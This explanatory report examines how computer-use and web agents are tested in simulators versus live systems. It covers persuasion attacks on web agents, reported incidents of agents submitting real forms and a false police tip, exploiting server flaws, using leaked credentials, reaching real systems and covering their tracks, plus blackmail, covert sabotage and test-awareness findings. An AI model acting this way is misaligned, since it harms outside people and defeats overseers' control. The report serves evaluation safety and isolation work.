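A second test covers eight benchmarks, after further training on 24,000 samples from real interfaces. In seven of them, the agent again has to find the right button or field on a saved screen. In the eighth, AndroidWorld, it completes whole tasks on a virtual Android phone. The version trained through interaction in the simulator scored 15.5% on AndroidWorld, compared with 12.1% for one that received only the further training, a difference of about four of the 116 tasks. Because the virtual phone responds to the agent's actions,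 this result is better evidence of transfer than the results on saved screens, but the phone is still a simulated environment.

"Real" can refer to where the screenshots came from, the software running in a virtual machine, or a live service with its own data and accounts. Only a test on a live service can measure the gap between simulation and deployment.

### Lower rates of harm

Paired comparisons are also useful for studying harmful behaviour, but a lower rate in live tests can be misleading. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies web pages that try to persuade an agent to do something unsafe. In one example, an agent filling in a customer survey comes across a prize draw that asks for a bank card number. The agent treats the request as part of its task and enters the number.

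The researchers tested five open-source web agents, all using GPT-4o by default, on pages built for the experiment. The pages combined five kinds of persuasion, such as urgency or a promised reward, with four kinds of unsafe action, including downloading untrusted files. On average, 67.5% of the attacks succeeded, though the rate may differ for newer models.

Wu and colleagues also reproduced some of the attacks on real web pages. In such a comparison, an attack can fail because the agent resists it or because the agent never reaches the harmful request. Real pages are often harder to use, so an agent may get stuck on a menu or close the page first.

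Suppose testers make 100 runs on each side. On the built pages, the agent reaches the request in 95 runs and complies in 57. On the live pages, it reaches the request in 50 and complies in 30. The overall compliance rate falls from 57% to 30%, but the agent complies with 60% of the requests it reaches in both cases. The agent is equally easy to deceive on the live pages but has more trouble using them, so a more capable agent might be deceived more often.

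As with added faults, testers should record one rate for all runs and another for runs in which the agent could have done harm. The first describes what happened to users during the test, while the second is a better guide to what might happen when the agent improves. The two groups of runs aren't perfectly comparable, because the live pages that an agent can use may be the simpler ones.

The same reasoning applies to the staff console. If the agent disables fewer wrong accounts live than in the simulator, testers should check whether it chose the right accounts or failed to reach the "Disable account" button. Detecting harms that occur once in hundreds of runs would require far more tasks than a paired comparison of this size includes.

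### Predicting scores and predicting rankings

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on the decision. To choose the best of several agents, a company needs simulated scores that rank them correctly. To decide whether the chosen agent is reliable enough to use, it also needs an estimate of the agent's live success rate.

Robotics researchers face the same problem when they test robots in simulation, and they use two measures that would also work for agents that operate screens. The first is the correlation between simulated and real scores across several agents. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and close to 0 when the scores have no linear relationship. A high correlation, like a matching order of agents, can occur despite a large gap between simulated and real scores. The correlation can be 1 even if every simulated score is 30 points too high.

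The second measure, mean maximum rank violation, considers how much a wrong ranking would cost. For each agent, testers look for other agents that the simulator placed in the wrong order relative to it, and record the largest live difference among them. They then average these values over all $N$ agents:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |r_i - r_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(s_i < s_j) \neq (r_i < r_j)\big]$$

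Here $s_i$ and $r_i$ are agent $i$'s simulated and real scores, and the bracketed term is 1 if the simulated and real scores order the pair differently and 0 if they agree. The metric is zero when the simulator ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose the company compares its current agent, A, with two others, and consider two possible sets of live results:

| Agent | Simulator | Live, first case | Live, second case |
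|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 72% | 60% |
| B | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation with simulator | | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 1.3 points | 9.3 points |

In both cases the simulator ranks A above B, but B does better live. The company loses only 2 points by choosing A in the first case, so the mistake hardly matters, but it loses 14 in the second. Counting wrongly ordered pairs would give one in each case, whereas the rank violation reflects the size of the loss.

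Both measures need results from several agents. *MobileGym*'s phone comparison has only two versions of one model. Any two points lie on a straight line, so its data can't show whether the simulator ranks agents correctly.

Across Cao and colleagues' four versions, the program's scores in the copies correlate with the live results at 0.97 and put the versions in the same order. With the model judge's scores, the correlation falls to 0.73. However, the three trained versions are within two live tasks of each other, so their order could change if the test were repeated. The high correlation comes mostly from the untrained version, which scored lowest both in the copies and live.

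The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* allows a similar comparison of four agents from different developers. The team reports results on MobileWorld, which uses a virtual Android phone, and on MobileWorld-Real, its own benchmark of more than 400 tasks on real phones.

| Agent | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% |
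| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% |

The agents rank in the same order on both benchmarks and the correlation is 0.98, but each agent scores 10 to 17 points higher on the real phones. Because the two benchmarks have different tasks, this difference doesn't show that real phones are easier to operate, and it isn't a simulation-to-deployment gap. The agreement in ranking is more informative, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 are less than a point apart on the phones. The figures also come from the developer of the top-ranked agent, who trained it on real phones as well as in simulation.

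These examples suggest that the company can use the test account to eliminate clearly weaker agents. If two agents score within a few points of each other on it, the company should run both on the live console before choosing one.

It also shouldn't assume that its 15-point gap will apply to the next version of its agent. In both *MobileGym* and Cao and colleagues' study, the gap grew after training in the simulator. It could also grow without training if staff keep rewriting the agent's instructions until its score in the test account improves, because some of those changes would help only in the test account. The company can limit the problem by setting some tasks aside while it revises the instructions, then running them in both the test account and the live console before it adopts the new version.

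## Testing on live websites without affecting other people

A paired comparison requires live runs, and a mistake in a live run can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. If the agent disables the wrong account, an employee can't work, and if it sends a form to a public agency, somebody there may have to deal with it. Testers therefore need to know what they can learn only from a live test, and how little of the live system the agent has to use for them to learn it.

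### What Online-Mind2Web measured

Most published live tests use public websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked claims that web agents complete nearly 90% of their tasks. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. A person needs at most 5 steps for the 83 easy tasks, 6 to 10 for the 143 medium ones, and 11 or more for the 74 hard ones. The researchers ran six agents on the tasks. At least two people judged each run from its screenshots and list of actions, and a third settled any disagreement.

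OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks. Of the more recent agents, only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Xue and colleagues concluded that earlier reports had been too optimistic.

"An Illusion of Progress?" attributes much of the optimism about web agents to WebVoyager, the live benchmark behind many of the high scores. To show how easy WebVoyager's tasks were, the paper tested a crude agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without using the website any further. It solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web and about 3% of the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web.

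Because human judging is slow and expensive, Xue and colleagues also developed WebJudge, which uses a model to judge runs. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, recommends OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. With that model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and the success rates it gave agents differed from those people gave by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

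The second figure is smaller because wrong verdicts in opposite directions partly cancel out. For a typical agent on 300 tasks, the two figures imply about 43 wrong verdicts, perhaps 27 in one direction and 16 in the other. That many errors may be acceptable when estimating an average score, but they would be a serious problem in a paired comparison of the same tasks, where each wrong verdict could create or hide a mismatch.

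WebJudge also ignores the agent's final reply, because replies often contain invented claims that could mislead the judge. A false report of success therefore can't raise or lower the score. Testers of the staff-account agent would have to check separately whether it accurately told the manager what happened to Barlow's access.

Princeton's HAL leaderboard has more recent independent scores on its *Online Mind2Web* page, where the HAL team reproduces the results itself. The best entry, SeeAct with GPT-5, completed 42.33% of the tasks. A second entry for GPT-5 at the same setting completed 32.00%. Each score comes from a single run, so the 10-point difference could be due to the software around the model, changes to the websites or, in part, chance. The HAL team has stopped adding new models, and the newest one listed dates from August 2025, so the page doesn't show how well current agents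 do.

### Why a lower live score isn't the gap

WebVoyager and the benchmark it is compared with both run on live websites, so the drop from about 90% to 61% does not show how much worse an agent performs when it moves from a simulator to the live web.

Xue and colleagues changed several things at once. They used more varied tasks on about nine times as many websites, and had people judge the runs. They also started each agent on a particular website and told it not to use Google, to prevent the shortcut their crude agent had used. Any of these changes could lower scores even if the live web had not become harder.

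Live test scores for Operator alone vary by 26 points. Xue and colleagues measured 61%, Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6%, and OpenAI reported 87% on WebVoyager.

Comparing Online-Mind2Web with a simulated benchmark such as WebArena has the same weakness, because the tasks and judges also differ. The studies above that ran the same tasks on copies of websites and on the originals are much better evidence about the gap, even though they are smaller.

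### Expired tasks, blocked visitors and regional differences

Tasks on live websites go out of date. Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% either no longer worked or had an outdated reference route. They promise to replace expired tasks in their own benchmark with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but agents tested a year apart may have attempted slightly different tasks.

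*WebCanvas*, a 2024 framework for live testing, is meant to reduce the problems caused by website changes by checking only the actions or states that a task requires. Its 542 tasks have 2,439 of these checkpoints, an average of 4.5 each, and its tools check for tasks whose steps have stopped working so that people can repair them. The best model completed 23.1% of the tasks, a result now of only historical interest. Xue and colleagues object that the checkpoints can also fail when a website changes. For example, a checkpoint tied to a particular web address would reject a correct run after the site's owner moved the page.

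Akkil and colleagues found more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with fixed dates, many of which have now passed. Some testers had moved the dates forward by eight months, and others didn't say what they had done. The choice of date affects the difficulty, because an agent that clicks through a calendar month by month needs more steps to reach a distant date. Akkil and colleagues instead calculate each date from the day the test runs, such as a hotel stay that begins 20 days later. The company could do the same with leaving dates in its account tasks.

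Websites also try to block automated visitors. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection against them, so their scores don't cover that part of the web. Akkil and colleagues warn that testers can no longer rely on careful site selection to avoid CAPTCHAs. Testers therefore have to decide how to count blocked runs. An agent that passes 150 of 300 tasks and is blocked on 30 others has a success rate of 50% if blocked runs count as failures and 55.6% if they are excluded.

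A website's content can also vary with the visitor's location. The sports site ESPN may show or hide whole sports depending on the country, Amazon changes its language, and websites in the European Union may have to display a cookie notice. Many published WebVoyager results don't include the agent's location. Akkil and colleagues suggest running every test from one country, which makes the results easier to compare but leaves other countries untested.

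An agent's success rate depends a lot on which websites are in the test. Akkil and colleagues found that Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

Even human judges disagree about live runs. Akkil and colleagues wrote clearer tasks and explicit success criteria, but their annotators still gave different verdicts in about one case in 25. Most of these researchers work at Emergence AI, which develops its own web agents, and Operator, the product they tested, belongs to a competitor. Its low score therefore deserves some caution, but anyone can easily check the faults the researchers found in WebVoyager's wording.

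One of those faults is a WebVoyager task that says to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, when it is only meant to have the agent find one. An agent that took the instruction literally might try to log in and pay. Akkil and colleagues changed "book" to "find", which makes the task safe but removes the login, payment and confirmation. Tests on public websites tend to leave out this kind of work because it needs an account and has consequences, but it makes up nearly all the work on a staff console.

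### Two forms that should not have gone out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that can occur when live tests go wrong: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld most of the organisations' names to protect their systems.

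Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an evaluation in which an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy sometimes failed to open, or the model closed it by accident. The model then opened the government's own website and submitted the real form, and it did so repeatedly.

The testers had built a copy of the form so that nothing would reach the government, but the agent's browser could still open the real one. When the copy disappeared, the real form was the obvious way to finish the task.

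The second form was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved killings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip, claiming to remember seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

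According to Anthropic, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or submitting "anything destructive", but didn't forbid it to submit forms. Search Engine Journal reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though Anthropic says further analysis might change that view.

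That explanation is plausible, but the recipient still can't tell example content from a real witness's account. The incident also shows the weakness of giving an agent a list of prohibited actions. Testers have to anticipate every harmful action, and the agent has to recognise that a false tip is "destructive". A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because it would have ruled out anything the testers overlooked.

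The police department's safeguards flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The department found no sign that anyone had gained access to its systems or data. Anthropic says all the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. But in this case the impact was small because the department's safeguards caught the tip, and nothing in the test's design would have stopped a detective from following it up.

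Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police department on 7 October, and that the department also called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. Faster reporting would therefore have helped much less than having a person or program check the agent's submissions on the day of the run.

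Anthropic's earlier account of its monitoring suggests why nobody noticed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records afterwards. A test that fills in example forms is unlikely to have looked high-risk.

### Reading can also cross a limit

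Several of the other cases began with tasks that required no change to any website. In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to identify where a photograph was taken. The model tried to use a local government's property map, but its ability to click through web pages was restricted. It found access credentials that the website sends to every visitor's browser and used them to query the map's server directly, which gave it data normally available for a fee. Mythos 5 did something similar with a state agency's dashboard while working for one of Anthropic's researchers.

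When an error stopped Claude Mythos Preview from completing a calculation with a university's public analysis tool, it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran the calculation there.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the report as persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction and carried on. Many cases began with an unclear or impossible task, so testers should confirm that a task can be completed before they run it live. Tests that deliberately make a task impossible, to see whether the agent will ask for help, should run in a simulator that isn't connected to anything else.

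The report gives examples, not rates, so a company can't use it to estimate how often its own agent would behave this way. Anthropic considers the cases much less serious than the intrusions during its cybersecurity tests, in which a misconfiguration left models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they had no access.

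### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An earlier restriction had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. Anthropic plans to keep the wider restriction until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably detect such behaviour. It also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and limited what Claude can do with tools such as web fetch.

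Anthropic has new measures for detecting and preventing the behaviour, which now operate during most evaluations and most internal use of its frontier models as agents. When it tried them on the reported cases, the measures blocked all of them. This check was necessary, but it is weak evidence that the measures will block future cases, because the developers already knew what the reported ones looked like. The police tip had been a surprise because nobody was looking for anything like it.

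The main objection to the cutoff is that offline tests are less realistic. Xue and colleagues argue that evaluation should be as close as possible to real use, and they chose live sites for that reason. Search benchmarks, which developers commonly use to compare models, run on the live internet by default. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic announced no change to web access in customer products in its report. If so, Claude would still use live websites when working for customers, while Anthropic tested it offline.

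The cutoff makes tests of some behaviours less realistic than others. A sealed test could have revealed the problem with the government form. When the practice copy failed, the model would have tried to open the real website, and the testers would have had a record of the blocked attempt. The police tip is harder to reproduce, because it came from sending the agent to pages nobody had selected. A team that builds copies of websites would probably include shops and calendars, but might never think of a homicide tip line. Testers could recover some of that variety by saving thousands of randomly chosen pages and letting the agent fill in their forms offline, while a program records what it tries to send.

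The cutoff makes most sense when an agent visits websites whose owners don't know about it, as in these tests. A company that tests an agent on its own console owns the accounts and can warn the staff, so it can control live tests much more tightly.

### Safer live designs

Several designs let an agent use a live or nearly live system while limiting the harm it can do, but each leaves out part of the task.

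| Design | What it tests | What it leaves untested | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tasks | Finding the right record among real data | Saving, confirming and every side effect | The agent sees private data or gets round an access limit |
| Sites whose owners have agreed | Whole tasks, including submission | Sites whose owners refuse, and staff who don't expect a test | A test record reaches somebody who hasn't heard about it |
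| Vendor test account | Whole tasks in the real product | Real staff, real data and connected systems | A message or connection leads out of the account |
| Blocked final submission | Everything up to the last click | The system's response, and whether the agent checks it | The block misses a request, or the agent finds another route |

Read-only tasks can test for the most common cause of live failures in the company's paired comparison, which was choosing the wrong one of two people with similar names. For example, the company could ask the agent to open the record of the Tom Barlow who leaves today and report his staff number. It should give the agent's account a role that can view records but not edit them, so that the server rejects any change the agent attempts.

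Screenshots from the live console would still contain employees' details, and the company would send them to whoever runs the model. OSU NLP Group lists privacy, along with cost and legal limits, among the reasons some teams can't run its full benchmark.

If a website's owner agrees to a test, the agent can complete the whole task. For example, a police department could have sent test tips to a separate queue and told its staff to expect them. The owner can also let the agent past the site's protection against automated visitors, though the result then won't show whether the agent could get past it in ordinary use. Consent takes time to arrange and is impossible to get for randomly chosen pages. Owners who agree may also have tidier websites than those who don't.

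Before using a vendor test account, the company should check what messages the account can send. If the invented manager's email address belongs to a real person, that person may receive a notice about an employee who doesn't exist. The company can avoid this by using only addresses on a domain it controls.

The last option is to let the agent work on the live site but block the final submission. Instructing the agent to stop is a poor way to do this, because it may not know which click is the last. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page.

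A proxy between the browser and the website is more dependable. It can let the agent load pages but block any request that would change data. Testers need to identify these requests carefully, because some websites save a draft at every step and others use the same kind of request for searching as for saving. It is safer to allow only requests that testers have listed as harmless than to block a list of dangerous ones, because an omission will then break the test instead of possibly disabling somebody's account.

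For Barlow, the proxy would hold the request that the browser sends when the agent clicks "Confirm". The validator could then check whether the request would disable the right account rather than delete it. The request would be good evidence of what the agent was about to do.

The run becomes less informative after that point. The record still reads "Active", so a careful agent will notice that the change failed and try again, while a careless one will report success. If the proxy returns a fake confirmation instead, the agent is working partly in a simulator, and every later page has to be consistent with that confirmation. The design therefore suits tasks with a single change at the end. Barlow's task requires several changes, since the agent must sign out his devices, disable the account and remove four group memberships.

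None of these designs tests whether a completed change takes effect on the company's own live system. The company still needs the fictional employees in its live directory to test that, with an administrator approving each change. It can limit the number of live runs by using the safer designs first. It should also warn the people who run payroll and the door badges, because the console may send their systems a notice that a fictional employee has left.

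### Checking that a simulated test can't reach the live system

As the government form shows, a copy isolates a test only if the agent can't reach the original. Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. When it searched the records of its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to an outside system being compromised.

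Its recommended practices for partners who run cybersecurity evaluations start with blocking internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the model's access key should stay outside the environment. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. The checks for the company's small replica of its console might go like this.

1. From the agent's own browser, a tester tries to open the live console and an unrelated public website, first by name and then by numerical address. All of these attempts should fail, and the replica should open. If the replica fails too, the connection may simply be down, and the test has shown nothing about isolation.
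2. The tester tries the agent's test password on the live console, which should reject it. The tester also searches the agent's machine for saved live passwords and sessions. Then, if the network block fails, the agent will still have no way to sign in.
3. The tester switches off the replica halfway through a trial run. The run should end with an error, and the network record should show whether the agent tried to go elsewhere.
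4. The replica contains an employee whose name exists nowhere else. After the trial runs, the tester searches the live console's logs for that name and for the test machine's address.

The third check would probably have exposed the problem with the government form before the evaluation began. It also takes little effort, because a replica will eventually fail on its own.

Anthropic also recommends having the model itself look for ways out of its isolated environment. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second isolated environment. Testers instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic says customers who use models with the normal safeguards don't need to follow these practices. A company testing a staff-account agent can reasonably leave out the escape attempt, but the other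 checks take little effort and protect against ordinary mistakes.

A vendor test account is harder to isolate because it is on the internet. The company can allow connections to that account's address and block everything else. But if the vendor serves test and live accounts from the same address, network rules can't separate them, so isolation depends entirely on the password and the account's permissions. The second check then matters most. The company should also make sure the browser has never been signed in to the live console.

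Anthropic advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim is false, the agent may doubt that what it sees is real, whereas an instruction still applies. Names can cause the same confusion. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, the invented target had the same name as a real website. The company's replica should therefore have an address clearly different from the live console's, and its invented staff shouldn't share names with real employees unless the test involves similar names.

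Finally, runs need to be monitored as they happen. Anthropic now uses a classifier that checks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. For the staff console, a simple rule that stops the run if the browser requests an address not on the permitted list would provide much of the same protection. For live tests, a program should also list everything the agent submitted that day, so that a person can review it and contact anyone affected before the next batch starts.

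## Whether the agent takes the test for real use

A sealed test protects people outside it, but it may give the agent signs that nothing is at stake. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the vendor test account, for example, it might ask an administrator before giving itself a higher role, but not do so on the live console. An agent can also behave worse in a test if it decides that the staff are invented and no mistake can hurt them. That agent becomes dangerous if it later mistakes the live console for another test copy.

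Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. To study it, testers have to distinguish between what they tell the agent, what the agent says it believes, and what its actions depend on. For example, an agent might read in its instructions that it is working in a test account, write that the staff look real, and then act the same way it would have in either a test or real use. To find out what the actions depend on, testers have to change the evidence about whether the agent is in a test and see whether its actions change too.

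### Better behaviour under suspicion

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up on 2025 experiments in which some models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said the scenario was a test.

That comparison doesn't prove that belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't decide which runs would contain which belief. Something else may have influenced both the statement and the action. Suppose a model reads the scenario closely in 50 of 100 runs and skims it in the rest. Close reading makes it more likely to notice that the story is contrived, and also more likely to notice a harmless way out. The results might look like this invented example:

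| | Blackmail when it said "test" | Blackmail when it said "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Read closely | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Skimmed | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All runs | 10 of 50 (20%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Blackmail is 30 percentage points more common in runs where the model called the situation "real", but that difference disappears once the runs are split by how closely the model read. The model may also choose an action first and then describe the situation to fit it.

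An experiment that directly changes the model's awareness of being tested gives better evidence. Lynch and colleagues mention one in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of recognising a test. In the original blackmail scenario, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole rise. Even so, a tester who saw only the 0% would have had too favourable a view of the model.

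The 2026 follow-up shows that models don't always behave better when they say they suspect a test. In one simulated deployment, a model works as a research agent on an AI training project it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. One fewer sabotaged run among the 12 would have made the two rates equal, so these runs can't show whether suspicion affected how often it sabotaged the project.

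Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced suspicion most often, and ten of the other eleven models never covertly sabotaged the project. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini both voiced suspicion and sabotaged the project because it recognised the scenario as a test. They also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini, so the comparison between models is weak.

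### Real systems that models took for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the opposite problem. The models' task was to find a piece of hidden information by breaking into a practice computer. The prompt said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

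Three models gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its released products.

| Model | What it said about the systems it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company, which it took to be part of the exercise | Took and changed user records, and carried on after recognising that the company was real |
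| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used one company's leaked credentials |
| Internal research model | They were part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into an outside system, then stopped |

Anthropic first read the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and environment around the model. On this view, the models had acted on a false statement from their testers, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

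In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. A longer investigation found that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the models pursued their task recklessly. It also uncovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

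### What Mythos 5 said and what it acted on

The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without the history. These instances judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified a result as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. The separate instances were asked directly, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the model in the original run did take a position in 72% of cases, calling the results part of a simulation.

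Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. When outside security scanners installed the software, it mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether this stated belief controlled the model's actions by replaying the run from just before the model committed to its plan. Adding signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead with its plan in about 45% of replays either way.

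If the model had been willing to act only because it believed it was in a simulation, its harmful actions should have become rarer as that belief weakened. The model gave up its original plan only when it was told bluntly that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to carry out the plan.

Asking Mythos 5 questions during the run was a poor way to learn what it believed. It acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers when the question was ordinary, and in 27% when the question promised that operators wouldn't read the reply. When it acknowledged possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

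The replays start in the middle of a run, after the model has already taken questionable steps, and the model may simply continue in the same direction. Other models judged most of the results, and Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the exact rates.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model spent much longer considering whether its surroundings were real. After its assigned target shut down, it tested the internet it could reach and concluded that it was in a complete replica. In that part of the run, it classed 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate instance that saw the same evidence piece by piece classed 66% that way. The model later recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack.

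In July, this looked like the behaviour Anthropic wanted. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, for up to ten actions at a time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always did when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. So its decision depended on whether it thought the company was real, but the company's name rarely convinced it.

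A low chance of stopping at any one point doesn't mean that the model would never have stopped. If each stretch of ten actions gave a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within 130 actions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{13} \approx 0.52$$

But a model that has rationalized continuing once may be more likely to do so again. Anthropic doesn't know how independent these decisions are, and if they are closely linked, the attack could have gone on indefinitely.

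The model was much more likely to give up when the instructions offered a way to do so. Anthropic added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. In every replay from the point where the target disappeared, the model used the command within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. A company can copy this measure with little effort by giving the agent that uses its staff account a working way to report that a task can't be done.

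### Believing that a system is real but permitted

Opus 4.7 presents a different problem, because it had correctly recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic paused the run at various points to ask, 89% of the model's answers identified the target as real, but 75% also claimed authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not.

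In replays, permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than realism did. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed an established business left the rate at about 67%. A banner prohibiting access cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

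For the staff console, testers need to know both whether the agent believes the accounts are real and what it thinks it is allowed to do with them. It might correctly believe that Thomas Barlow in the warehouse is a real employee and still assume that it may disable any account the console lets it open.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar incident on 28 July, two days before Anthropic published its disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers for cyber misuse.

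In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

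An agent could behave this way whether it knew it was dealing with real people or thought it was playing a part in a simulation. AISI says that its analysis gives "a mixed picture" and that it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

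The 10 runs aren't 10 independent pieces of evidence. Most of the activity came from one agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Resetting the simulated network doesn't undo changes a run makes on the live internet, so one run can affect the next.

### From cybersecurity tests to office work

The Anthropic and AISI incidents all occurred in cybersecurity tests where safeguards were off and the agent's task was to break into something. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would act this way when doing ordinary browser work from a staff account. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says its production safeguards would have added protection that the tests lacked.

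Part of the pattern does occur in screen-based office tasks, though. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records, it found episodes in which the model took reckless or dishonest actions and excused them because the website or application was simulated. These episodes made up about 0.025% of training episodes, and most came from one group of graphical-interface tasks. Faults in these tasks had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model then tried alternatives such as inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords and bypassing logins. In one episode it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

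The model was right that these systems were simulated, but that would excuse its actions only if it could reliably tell a simulation from a live system, and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July showed that it couldn't. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. If the staff-account agent resets another employee's password in the test account, the company should count it as a failure even if the agent correctly explains that the employee is fictional.

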